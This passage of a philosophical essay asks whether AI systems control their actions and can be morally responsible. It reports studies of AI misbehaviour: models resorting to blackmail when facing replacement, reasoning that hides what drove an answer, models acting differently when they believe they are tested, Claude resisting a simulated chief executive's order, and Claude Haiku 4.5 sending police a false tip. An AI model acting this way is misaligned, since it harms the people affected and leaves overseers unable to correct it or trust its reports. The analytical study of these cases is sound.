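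He is right about the soft drink, but his point about explanation establishes less than he wants. An economist explaining why a shopper bought tea starts with what the shop sells and the shopper can afford, then uses the shopper's preferences to derive the purchase. The economist doesn't have to assume that the shopper might have bought coffee with exactly the same beliefs and preferences. The explanation requires only that coffee was available, setting the shopper's preferences aside, and the optimiser has alternatives in that sense too.

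### "Could" as "would have, if it had ranked higher"

McCarthy worked out this weaker sense in detail because he wanted robots to reason about their own options. His motto is "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy. To find out what one component of a system can do, he imagines disconnecting its outputs and sending arbitrary signals in their place. The component can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would produce it.

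McCarthy illustrates this with a small deterministic system. In simplified form, a counter starts at 0 and never goes down. One component adds 1 or 2 at each step, and its rule makes it add 2 at the first step. Another component can add only even numbers. The counter will therefore never show 1, although the first component can make it do so by adding 1 at the first step and the second component can't. So even though the system has only one possible future, some things a component won't do are still things it can do.

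The answer depends on where we draw the boundary between a person and everything outside him. If we draw it at the joints, we have to say that he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If we draw it at the nerves, his muscles limit him, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we draw it further in, at an imaginary organ of will, he can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks each of these senses of "can" has its uses. If we kept narrowing, we would reach a sense in which people can do only what they actually do, and we would have no use for the word.

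For the plant's program, one natural division is between the ranking and the equipment. The program can then do all three options, since it would have carried out any of them had it ranked first. If the storage tank is already full, the program can't store the waste, even if storage is still on its list. If the program can send messages, then in one sense it can call the recycling firm across the road, but in another sense it can't, because recycling isn't in its option set.

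McCarthy's later paper adds an account of choosing. One part of the agent works out what each action would lead to, and another part picks the action with the preferred result:

Choose(a₁, a₂) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁) to Result(a₂), and a₂ otherwise

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can get $2 million by one action or $1 million by another and prefers more money to less. The results of the two actions don't by themselves determine which one John will take. Once we add his preference and the rule for choosing, it follows that he takes the $2 million. McCarthy sees no conflict between this determinism and John's having alternatives, because the deterministic process has to use a list of open possibilities to reach its result.

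The computer scientist Gary Drescher defends much the same idea in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). He imagines a deterministic virtual world in which a creature can step one way to some fruit or the other way off a cliff. The creature steps towards the fruit because it has worked out what would happen in each case. Drescher calls this process choice, and says it still takes place when the outcome is predetermined, just as a computer still adds up numbers when the total is predetermined.

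This is a good answer to fatalism, but Drescher draws a further conclusion that makes his notion of choice too broad for responsibility. In a deterministic universe, only some possible states of the world a billion years ago would lead to his right hand being up now. By raising it, he can ensure that the actual state was one of them. He accepts that this doesn't cause or change the past, but he maintains that he has exactly as much choice about that past state as about his hand. Few people would blame anyone for the state of the universe a billion years ago, so control must require more than a choice in Drescher's sense. One candidate is List's condition that the agent's own states cause the action.

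Explaining "could have" as "would have, if" also faces an old objection. Someone with a paralysing fear of dogs would have stroked a dog if she had chosen to, but it doesn't follow that she could have stroked it, because her fear stopped her from choosing to. Similarly, a program would store the waste if storage ranked first, but its scoring rule might penalise storage so heavily that no evidence could ever put it first.

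In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) discuss the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. They propose that he could have holed it if he does so in some possible situation similar enough to the real one. The range of situations shouldn't be so wide that it includes ones where years of lessons have made the golfer a champion, because then even a hopeless golfer could have holed the putt. But they see no good reason to narrow it to situations identical to the real one. Austin himself said that further experiments might confirm his belief, and anyone who tries the putt again does so in conditions that are only similar.

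The two programs differ on this test. The ordinary plant program stores the waste if the estimated chance of a fine rises from 20% to just over 30%, which is a small change. Treatment is more remote, because it ranks first only if the chance of a fine is above 40% and the chance of a leak is above 15%, up from 10%. The program with the huge penalty does not store the waste in any of these situations. On this view, "could" is a matter of degree, and there is no exact answer to how similar a situation must be to count.

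Taylor and Dennett use chess programs as one of their examples. In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, they point out that a computer's random-number generator isn't really random and produces the same digits every time the computer restarts. A program that uses those digits at its "choice" points would replay its games exactly. Finding out whether it could have castled in a game it lost therefore means checking whether it castles in similar positions or with different digits, because replaying the same game would only produce the same moves.

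Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, describes Dennett's larger aim as showing that not everything in a deterministic universe is inevitable. McCarthy thinks avoidability covers more than choice. A species that evolves a blink reflex can avoid eye injuries that were once unavoidable, but blinking isn't a choice. An animal that weighed the danger to its eyes before going through some bushes would be making one. Dennett told McCarthy that he saw no significant free will in the reflex either. Machines raise the same problem, since a thermostat also does different things in similar situations. Being able to do otherwise in Taylor and Dennett's sense therefore can't be enough for choice, and McCarthy's requirement that the system compare the alternatives is a sensible addition.

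Incompatibilists will side with Austin and say that only identical conditions count. They will then have to deny that the program has alternatives, but if determinism is true, they will also have to deny that the people who work at the plant have any.

### Responsibility without alternatives

Perhaps alternatives don't matter. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for an action even when they couldn't have done anything else. Suppose a plant manager is deciding what to do with waste, and a colleague who wants it discharged into the river has secretly put a device in her brain. If she were about to decide on anything else, the device would make her decide to discharge it. She decides to discharge it on her own, to save money, and the device does nothing. She couldn't have avoided the decision, yet she seems fully to blame for it.

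A similar case is easy to build for the program. An engineer adds a second program that replaces any decision other than "discharge", but the first program ranks discharge top anyway, so the second never acts. If the manager had control, it is hard to see why an unused second program would take control away from the first.

Cases like this also count against the weaker sense of "could". Even if the manager had ranked storage first, she would still have discharged the waste. If she is nevertheless responsible, her responsibility depends on how she actually came to act, which is the idea behind Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control.

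Incompatibilists have a well-known reply. They ask how the device could know what she was about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees her decision, it was already determined, and an incompatibilist won't agree that she is to blame. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, she could still have decided otherwise before the device stepped in. The first case applies to a deterministic program. Frankfurt cases are therefore unlikely to persuade an incompatibilist, but they give a compatibilist good reason not to make the whole argument depend on alternatives. List still requires alternatives, partly because ordinary people think of a free choice as a fork in the road.

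Courtenage describes a related case in which someone secretly limits a man to actions that harm a particular victim. The man can damage the victim's reputation or empty the victim's bank account, and he is still responsible for what he does if he really wanted to do it. So having few options doesn't by itself mean that a machine lacks control. Courtenage's objection to machines is about what shapes their preferences.

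### Randomness

Some people look for a machine's freedom in randomness instead. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom List quotes, wrote that certain artificial agents already have a kind of freedom because they are non-deterministic. They added that such agents could have acted differently if they had chosen to, and could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. This second claim is close to the views of McCarthy and Dennett and doesn't require randomness. List takes "non-deterministic" in the first claim to mean non-deterministic at the level of agency.

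Courtenage replies that if a machine does A because of a random factor, that does not mean it intended to do A. He distinguishes the machine from a person who throws dice to decide between two actions, whom we would still blame for any harm. The person chose to use the dice and to obey them, he says, while the machine's designers made both decisions for it. He adds that randomness affects which option the machine takes, not which options it has.

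His first point is convincing. The random version of the plant's program treats the waste 9% of the time, even though it ranks treatment last. The random draw makes another action possible by weakening the connection between the program's evaluation and its action, and that connection was the reason for thinking the program had control.

The comparison with the person works only for randomness that designers build in. A program can also have "decide at random" as one of its options and rank it first. In rock-paper-scissors, any regular pattern helps a clever opponent, so a program that compares ways of playing may well find that random play scores best. It then plays randomly because of its own evaluation, as the person does. Courtenage could still say that the designers fixed the objective behind that evaluation, but that is his general argument about design, and the randomness does not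 strengthen it.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet applies the point about randomness to language models. They may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which can look like choosing, but he thinks that randomness makes an output less determinate without making it the model's own. His full argument has four premises:

1. Only a commitment-bearing agent can be morally responsible.
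2. To bear commitments, an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be capable of self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, the kind that includes most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.

Therefore, these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

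A commitment-bearing agent's actions express commitments that it can answer for, as when someone deliberately deceives a friend, but not when someone hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure. Intentionality here means being *about* something, not intending an action. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to that person. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own, so that one can later stand by it or disown it.

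Keshet agrees with compatibilists that free will doesn't require indeterminism and that it consists in responding to reasons and owning one's actions. He argues that language models do neither, because statistical correlations govern their output. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

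Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but that has little to do with his conclusion. Developers can switch sampling off and have the model take the most probable token every time. Keshet wouldn't think this made the model an agent, so he shouldn't think sampling is what stops it from being one. His argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which he supports mainly by describing how the models learn statistical patterns in text and continue them. List would answer that a true description at a low level doesn't rule out beliefs and goals at a higher one, just as a true description of neurons doesn't rule them out in people. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models form internal representations of space and time that stay stable when the wording of the prompt changes. That is some evidence of representation, but it doesn't show that the representations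 mean anything *to the model*, which is what Keshet asks for. However, Keshet gives no test for when they do.

Keshet also considers models that write several candidate answers and select one. He says that none of the usual ways of selecting involves recognising a reason as a reason. This is plausible for a model that gives its most frequent answer, since frequency is no reason to act. It is less plausible for a system that selects a plan because it predicts that the other plans would cost more or do more damage. A person would give these considerations as reasons, and it takes further argument to show that the system doesn't treat them as reasons.

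His argument covers only systems that learn by predicting the next token and produce their output by sampling, so it doesn't apply to the plant's program or to the helpdesk system in which a solver does the ranking. His first two premises are more general, and he could extend the argument by saying that the plant program's figures are about fines and leaks only because people interpret them that way, just as people give the thermometer's reading its meaning. That may be true, but it would be an objection about what the figures mean, and it would apply equally to a program that compared its options perfectly and left nothing to chance.

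## Whether the ranking is what produces the action

Ranking gives a machine control over its choices only if the ranking is what makes the machine act. A system can compare its options carefully and then act for some other reason. People do this too, as when a manager has a good case for promoting one of her staff but promotes him only because he is her cousin. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a reason explains an action only if it both makes sense of the action and causes it. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that the standard view of agency also requires beliefs and desires to have a causal link to what the agent does.

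### Difference-making causes

List calls this requirement causal control. An agent has it when its intentional states, such as its beliefs, goals and intentions, are difference-making causes of its actions. A state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state in other similar circumstances, the agent would also perform the action.

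List gives the example of raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. His intention to vote yes is a difference-making cause of the action, because he wouldn't raise his arm without it and would raise it again if he had the same intention at a similar meeting. The exact state of his neurons at that moment is not a difference-making cause, because with slightly different neural activity he would still have intended to vote yes and raised his arm. List also explains the idea in terms of control variables, which are quantities whose changes systematically change an outcome. To find out whether an AI system has causal control, he asks whether the control variables for its actions are sometimes its representations and goals, or always details of the underlying algorithm.

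The chemical plant's program passes the test easily. If the chance of a fine rises from 20% to 35%, or the owners count damage to the river as a loss of 5, the program stores the waste instead of discharging it. It still discharges the waste if the figures stay the same and only the computer or the day changes.

Raising the estimated chance of a fine from 20% to 25% doesn't change the program's action, because storage becomes cheaper only above 30%. This doesn't show that the program ignores its estimates. In a test of an unfamiliar system, an unchanged action is evidence only if the change was large enough to rank a different option first. For the same reason, the cause of the action here is the estimate being below 30%, not its being exactly 20%.

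The version of the program that draws its action at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, is a less clear case. It discharges the waste 67% of the time, so the same ranking in similar circumstances often leads to a different action. But when the chance of a fine rises to 35%, the probability of discharge falls to 31% and storage becomes the most likely action at 51%. The ranking is still a control variable, but it gives the program less control over its actions, and List accepts that control comes in degrees.

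List's test gives a strange result if an idle backup program would replace any decision other than "discharge". The plant would then have discharged the waste whatever the first program ranked top, so by his test the ranking is not a difference-making cause. If an idle program can't take control away, the natural fix is to test only the process that actually ran, with the backup switched off. List might not want this fix, since he thinks free will requires alternatives and the backup removes those too.

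Passing the test may also not be quite enough. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire cause the other man to fall, but he doesn't drop him on purpose. Similarly, suppose that whenever the plant's program ranks discharge first, a bug in that part of the code crashes the computer, and the outlet valve opens because the power has failed. Both counterfactuals are true, but the program hasn't controlled the valve. The ranking has to cause the action through the process that carries out whatever the program ranks first.

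### Planners and rationalisers

A planner is built so that its ranking produces its action. The plant's program sends the name of the top-ranked option to the equipment, and Meta's robot arm searches for the movement with the best predicted result and then makes it. An engineer can find the line of code that turns the comparison into a command.

A different program could follow the fixed rule "always discharge" and afterwards write a report comparing the costs of the three options. On an ordinary day, its records would look exactly like the planner's, but an investigator could tell the two programs apart by changing the figures. If the chance of a fine rose to 35%, the planner would store the waste, while the other program would still discharge it and perhaps write that storage tanks are prone to leaks.

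The order of events doesn't reliably show whether a ranking produced an action. A planner might act first and print its calculation a minute later, and the printout would still accurately describe what drove the action. The fixed-rule program is a rationaliser because the costs in its report had no influence on what it did.

People rationalise too. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality and none mentioned its position. We don't conclude that shoppers have no control over what they buy. Similarly, a machine that gives a false explanation of one action might still have control over it, but its explanation can't be the evidence that it does.

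### What language models write and what they do

Language-model agents fall somewhere between the planner and the rationaliser, because they write their comparisons in the same stream of text as their decisions. In the most recent studies, Yamin and colleagues (2026) and Vatsa and Eiers (2026) each found a gap between the probabilities that language models estimate and the decisions they make.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more directly in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, a game in which each button gives a different average reward and the model has to find the best one. The prompt told the model to score each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the model has tried it, then press the button with the highest score. The largest model's written reasoning was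 correct 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation, it pressed the button with the best past average in 58% of cases and the button with the highest score in only 21%.

So the written ranking usually didn't produce the action, but another ranking may have, since choosing the button with the best past average also means choosing the top of a ranking. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, which is harder to see as an evaluation of anything.

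In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for causes that written reasoning leaves out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. They then examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are several generations old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

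This result shows that the reasoning was incomplete, but incomplete reasoning can still determine an answer, as when a juror follows a careful argument that began from a prejudice. To find out whether the written reasoning affects the answer, one has to change it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The final answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever changed on others. How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning can therefore vary from task to task, even for the same model.

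Researchers can sometimes trace the internal steps that produce a model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. In another case, they gave it a hard calculation along with a suggested answer, and it worked backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate steps that would fit. The false account of the addition is harmless because a real calculation produced the answer, but the backwards reasoning is rationalisation, since the suggested answer determined the steps that were meant to support it.

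### Preferences and whether they steer

A person might rank vegetarian dishes above meat in every survey and still order a burger at every lunch. The survey answers could be sincere and consistent without determining what the person orders. Research on the preferences of language models has the same problem, because the ranking a model gives when asked may not be what produces its actions.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of about 500, such as receiving a sum of money or saving some number of lives. They fitted a utility to each outcome and checked how well the utilities predicted the choices. Larger models had more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models' preferences over gambles also roughly matched the expected utility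 of the possible results.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that these answers reveal stable preferences. They argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that forcing a model to pick one of two options can create the appearance of a preference. One of the most widely reported results of *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, and much of that pattern disappeared when the model could answer that it had no preference. The objection is serious for particular rankings, especially of lives, but weaker against the general finding, because an artefact of the question format wouldn't obviously make larger models more coherent.

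Mazeika and colleagues tried to connect preferences with behaviour. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the utilities derived from the forced choices. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the same preferences operate in both formats. But the test recorded only what the models said they would do, and the same habits of speech could produce both sets of answers.

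Simulations in which a model can act come closer to showing what controls its behaviour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a scenario in which Claude noticed that a new Anthropic model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Claude to drop the matter, but Claude kept raising the alarm. If the latest instruction from the top were the control variable for Claude's behaviour, the order would have stopped it. Showing that concern about safety was the control variable would also require a matching scenario in which the new model passed its test and Claude stayed quiet. The Bureau adds that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about what they prove.

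A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated cases in which a model pursues "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. This is a causal claim, so it needs a comparison to support it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an earlier study in the same line of work by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, included one. Models sometimes resorted to blackmail when a company planned to replace them or had goals that conflicted with theirs. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. This is better evidence that a goal steers action than consistent answers to a questionnaire, because the action changed when the researchers changed something relevant to the supposed goal. It still doesn't establish that the models ranked their options, since a learned reaction to threats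 could produce the same result.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

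According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The website contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

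Whether the act came from the model's own evaluation depends partly on how one describes the act. Fourie traces the modern debate about intention to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom an intentional action is one to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Anscombe also pointed out that a single action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who pumps poisoned water into a house may pump the water on purpose without poisoning anyone on purpose. Haiku may likewise have completed a form on purpose without deceiving the police on purpose.

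Anthropic's view, which Bot Mutiny quotes, is similar. The company thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says further analysis may change its view. The text gives this view some support. The model asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty, which a model trying to mislead a detective probably wouldn't do. The phrase about a matching description also looks like a stock sentence of the sort people write in tips, rather than one invented for this case. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, and a careless attempt at deception would look much the same.

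To attribute the deception to the model's evaluation, one would have to know at least what options it represented, whether it understood that real investigators might read the tip, and what goal the submission served. Its understanding of the situation matters a great deal. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that in a set of extreme scenarios the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that the company therefore doesn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Such a belief can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four unrelated cases in which Claude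 was told that it was in a simulation without internet access but was in fact online. If Haiku mistook the police form for a practice page, the failure would be mainly one of knowledge.

Even a full record of the model's written reasoning wouldn't settle the matter, for the reasons that the hint experiments give. The better method would be to run the model many times on copies of the page that lead nowhere, and change one thing at a time:

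- State clearly that detectives read every tip. If the model stops submitting, its view of the consequences makes a difference.
- Replace the murder with a survey about a restaurant. If the model submits both forms equally often, the presence of a form is the control variable, and nothing about the murder is.
- Say that a completed but unsent form counts as a finished task. If the model then leaves the form unsent, it was submitting in order to finish the task.
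- Change the street name or the page layout. If the model submits a tip on only one version in fifty, the original act may have been close to a fluke.

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune reports an experiment of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the case as submitting a sensitive form when the model "should not have", which is a judgment about the action, not its cause. The published accounts establish that the model wrote the false statement and sent it, and that its instructions did not rule this out. They make it plausible that the model was pursuing its task. They don't establish that it compared sending the tip with not sending it, or that any such comparison led it to send the tip.

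### Weakness of will

Someone who decides that fruit would be the better dessert, all things considered, but eats cake anyway shows what philosophers call weakness of will. Her ranking didn't produce her action. Still, unlike a sleepwalker, she acted intentionally and could have chosen the fruit, and it would be reasonable to expect her to keep to her diet.

She keeps her control on List's account because it requires an agent's intentional states to make the difference, but doesn't require the deciding state to be a judgment about what is best. Her intention to eat the cake meets both counterfactuals. She therefore has control over an action that goes against her ranking, which is awkward for the view that ranking *is* control. A defender of that view has to say that control lies in the capacity to act on one's ranking, which she has but fails to use.

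It is hard to say what separates a weak-willed person who eats the cake from an addict who can't stop. In the 1970s the philosopher Gary Watson asked why, if she really tried to resist and failed, we shouldn't say that the desire was too strong for her. His answer was that the weak-willed person gives in to desires that ordinary self-control would have defeated, while a compulsive desire is too strong even for that. A rough test is whether she would have left the cake alone with her doctor at the table. If so, she had the capacity to resist, but if only a locked door would have stopped her, she probably didn't.

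The same check can be applied to machines, and there is no good reason to refuse the allowance to those that pass. Some of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested acted against their own probabilities much less often when the prompt asked them to work through the payoffs. Since this is only a small change in the situation, it suggests that those models could act on their estimates all along. Schmied and colleagues also narrowed the gap in Gemma 2, but by training the models further. Like years of lessons for Austin's hopeless golfer, further training changes what the model can do, so this result doesn't show that the original model could act on its estimates.

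The source of the lapse also matters. The woman who takes the cake acts on a desire of her own. When the plant's random program treats the waste, the action it ranks last, the cause is a random draw and not a competing goal, so the lapse is more like a twitch than giving in to temptation. Gemma's preference for the button with the best past average is closer to the human case, because it has a consistent aim that competes with the calculation. But Watson's standard is hard to apply to Gemma, because it depends on how much self-control one can expect of a normal adult, and nobody has settled what to expect of a normal language model.

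The ordinary plant program can't be weak-willed, because it has no other motive that could override its ranking. That makes it more reliable than a person on a diet, but this reliability is no more a sign of self-control than a thermostat's is.

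## Whether pursuing a goal well amounts to responding to moral reasons

A machine can act on its ranking every time and still rank its options by the wrong criteria. The chemical plant's first program scored its three options by money alone, so no fact about the river could affect its decision to pour the waste into it. Courtenage and List would say that such a program lacks moral understanding, which they treat as separate from control. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza count some moral understanding as part of control. If they are right, a machine that pursues its goal perfectly could fail the control condition because it ignores moral reasons.

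### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza think that responsibility requires guidance control. An agent can have guidance control without being able to do otherwise, as the plant manager with the device in her brain does. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) illustrates guidance control with a driver who steers his car to the right, in contrast to one who swerves because he sneezes.

An agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" means the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis. The word "own" excludes cases like hypnosis, where someone else has taken over the agent's thinking. An implanted mechanism might respond to reasons very well, so ownership and responsiveness need separate tests.

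The word "moderately" marks a compromise between strong and weak responsiveness. Strongly responsive agents would act otherwise whenever they had sufficient reason to, but requiring this for responsibility would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong. Weakly responsive agents would act otherwise for a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who is weakly responsive but still doesn't seem responsible, because the situations in which he would refrain from stealing form a strange pattern.

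Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the moderate version, which works like this:

1. Hold fixed the kind of mechanism that produced the action.
2. Consider situations in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. The agent must recognise the reason in enough of them to form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
3. In at least one of these situations, the agent must act otherwise for that reason.

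Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, but wouldn't recognise a price of $6 million as one. Unless she can explain this, she doesn't understand prices as reasons, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that she isn't responsible for buying the ticket.

The requirement to act on reasons is much easier to meet than the requirement to recognise them. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) imagine Marcia, who is depressed and breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. She knew that she ought to go, and she would have left her flat for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so she still counts as responsive to reasons. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film. Coates and Swenson think he is more to blame, since a much smaller change in the situation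 would have made him go.

### The river before and after it has a price

The program that scores options by money alone is very good at recognising financial reasons. It switches to storage once a fine is likely enough and doesn't switch back when a fine is even more likely, so its choices are consistent. It also acts on every financial reason it recognises.

The program does not respond to moral reasons. If a village downstream drank from the river, but the chance and size of the fine stayed the same, the program would still discharge the waste. Fines can hide this failure. If regulators fined the plant in proportion to the damage, the program's choices would roughly follow the damage, but only for as long as the fines did. Learning more about the inspectors could make the program better at pursuing its goal but worse at avoiding harm. If it learned that they rarely work on Sundays, when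 the chance of a fine is 2%, the expected cost of discharging on a Sunday would fall to 0.2, and the program would dump its waste then.

The program isn't responsive to moral reasons just because its owners could add a term for the river to its objective. The test holds the mechanism fixed, and changing the objective would create a different mechanism. Similarly, a brain surgeon's ability to make a callous man responsive to suffering doesn't mean that he is already responsive to it.

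Once the owners price the damage at 5, the program stores the waste. But if the price is 5 whatever the river is like, the program is responding only to the owners' figure and still can't distinguish a village's water supply from a drainage ditch. To respond to the river's condition, it would have to calculate the damage from facts such as how many people drink the water. It would then discharge the waste when the damage was less than about 1.1, store it when the damage was between 1.1 and 10, and treat it above that. This pattern is as easy to understand as an ordinary shopper's response to prices.

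A different program technically passes Fischer and Ravizza's test, but less convincingly. It writes an accurate report on the harm to the river but still scores its options by money alone. It recognises moral reasons in one sense, and it acts differently when fines rise. That is enough to pass, because the test doesn't require the reason it acts on to be moral. Fischer and Ravizza defend this leniency by saying that reactivity is "all of a piece", so an agent that can act on one reason can act on any. Many philosophers doubt this even of people, and it is plainly false of this program, because the report doesn't affect the score. A test for machines should therefore require them to act on some moral reasons, not just describe them.

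Todd and Tognazzini raise a further problem with the case of Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, can't recognise yours. His pattern of recognising reasons is regular enough to pass the test, yet it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you. If we say instead that the pattern isn't understandable, he escapes blame for slapping other people too, which is also wrong. One repair they consider would require the agent to be able to recognise the actual reason against the action.

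This repair matters for machines because their objectives often include only a few harms. A program that counts damage to the river but not to the workers' lungs might control what it does to the river but not to the workers. So whether such a machine has guidance control may depend on the kind of reason in question.

### Prices and prohibitions

The program treats harm to the river as an expense, which people who refuse to poison a river don't usually do. If the tank is full and the cost of treatment rises from 4 to 8, the program discharges the waste, because the fine and the damage together come to 7.

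Trading harms against savings doesn't by itself show that the machine fails to recognise a moral reason. People do this too, as when a council decides that a dangerous junction isn't worth rebuilding. Someone who judges actions only by their results might say that a moral reason is just the weight given to a harm, and that the owners' only possible mistake is to set it too low.

A better objection is that a fixed penalty leaves out much of what makes the harm a reason against the discharge. That reason would be weaker if the villagers had freely agreed to the discharge in return for a new well, and stronger if the plant had promised them never to discharge anything. The penalty is 5 in either case. A designer could add terms for consent and promises, and each addition would make the program respond more like a decent person.

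The owners could instead forbid discharge by removing it from the machine's options. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes targets an agent has to reach, such as parking a car, from constraints it must always respect, such as avoiding collisions. Lampert, in *Persons, Agents, and Machines*, quotes the philosopher John Ladd, who thought people's rights could enter an organisation's decisions only as such constraints.

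With this prohibition, no saving is large enough to make the program discharge the waste, which is closer to how most people think about poisoning a village. But the program also refuses to discharge a batch of clean water, or to make a small discharge that would stop the tank from bursting over the village. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, the prohibition is less responsive than a price that varies with the damage, because no fact about the river can change what the program does. The prohibition also covers only the act of discharging waste, not other ways of harming the river, so the program now stores the waste and accepts a 10% chance that the tank will leak into the same river.

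Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes a program instructed not to make people cry. It would refuse to vaccinate children. A programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the rule is still a stand-in for avoiding suffering, and it will fail in cases nobody foresaw. Owners may have good reason to impose a strict prohibition on a program whose judgement they don't trust, but the program doesn't act on that reason.

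### Is the right pattern enough?

Functionalists can say that recognising a reason consists in responding to it in the right pattern, so a program with enough of the right terms in its objective would recognise moral reasons. Gogoshin (2021) requires even less. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, she argues that robots that reliably follow moral rules can be morally responsible, because our practice of blaming people detects and encourages nothing more than good behaviour. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move, but breaks his promise because he wants to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment motivates him to do better next time, but he is moved by the sting of disapproval, not by the fact that he promised.

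Gogoshin's standard seems too low for control. In a town where inspectors catch every discharge, a program that ranks actions only by money would reliably avoid polluting the river, but only because of the fines. Gogoshin wouldn't say that the program responded to moral reasons, since she treats moral autonomy as a higher standard than blame requires. Her argument therefore supports a less demanding idea of responsibility, not the claim that behaving well amounts to recognising reasons. A functionalist who wants to defend that claim has to ask, as Fischer and Ravizza do, what the machine would do if the inspectors left.

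Véliz thinks that even a robot that behaved correctly in all such situations wouldn't necessarily be responding to moral reasons. A robot might offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but she says the stranger's difficulty is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because it doesn't matter to the robot. She also cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve moral praise only if they act for the same reasons that make the action right. Sifakis similarly thinks that a trustworthy agent must conform to the norms that govern its behaviour and be able to understand them.

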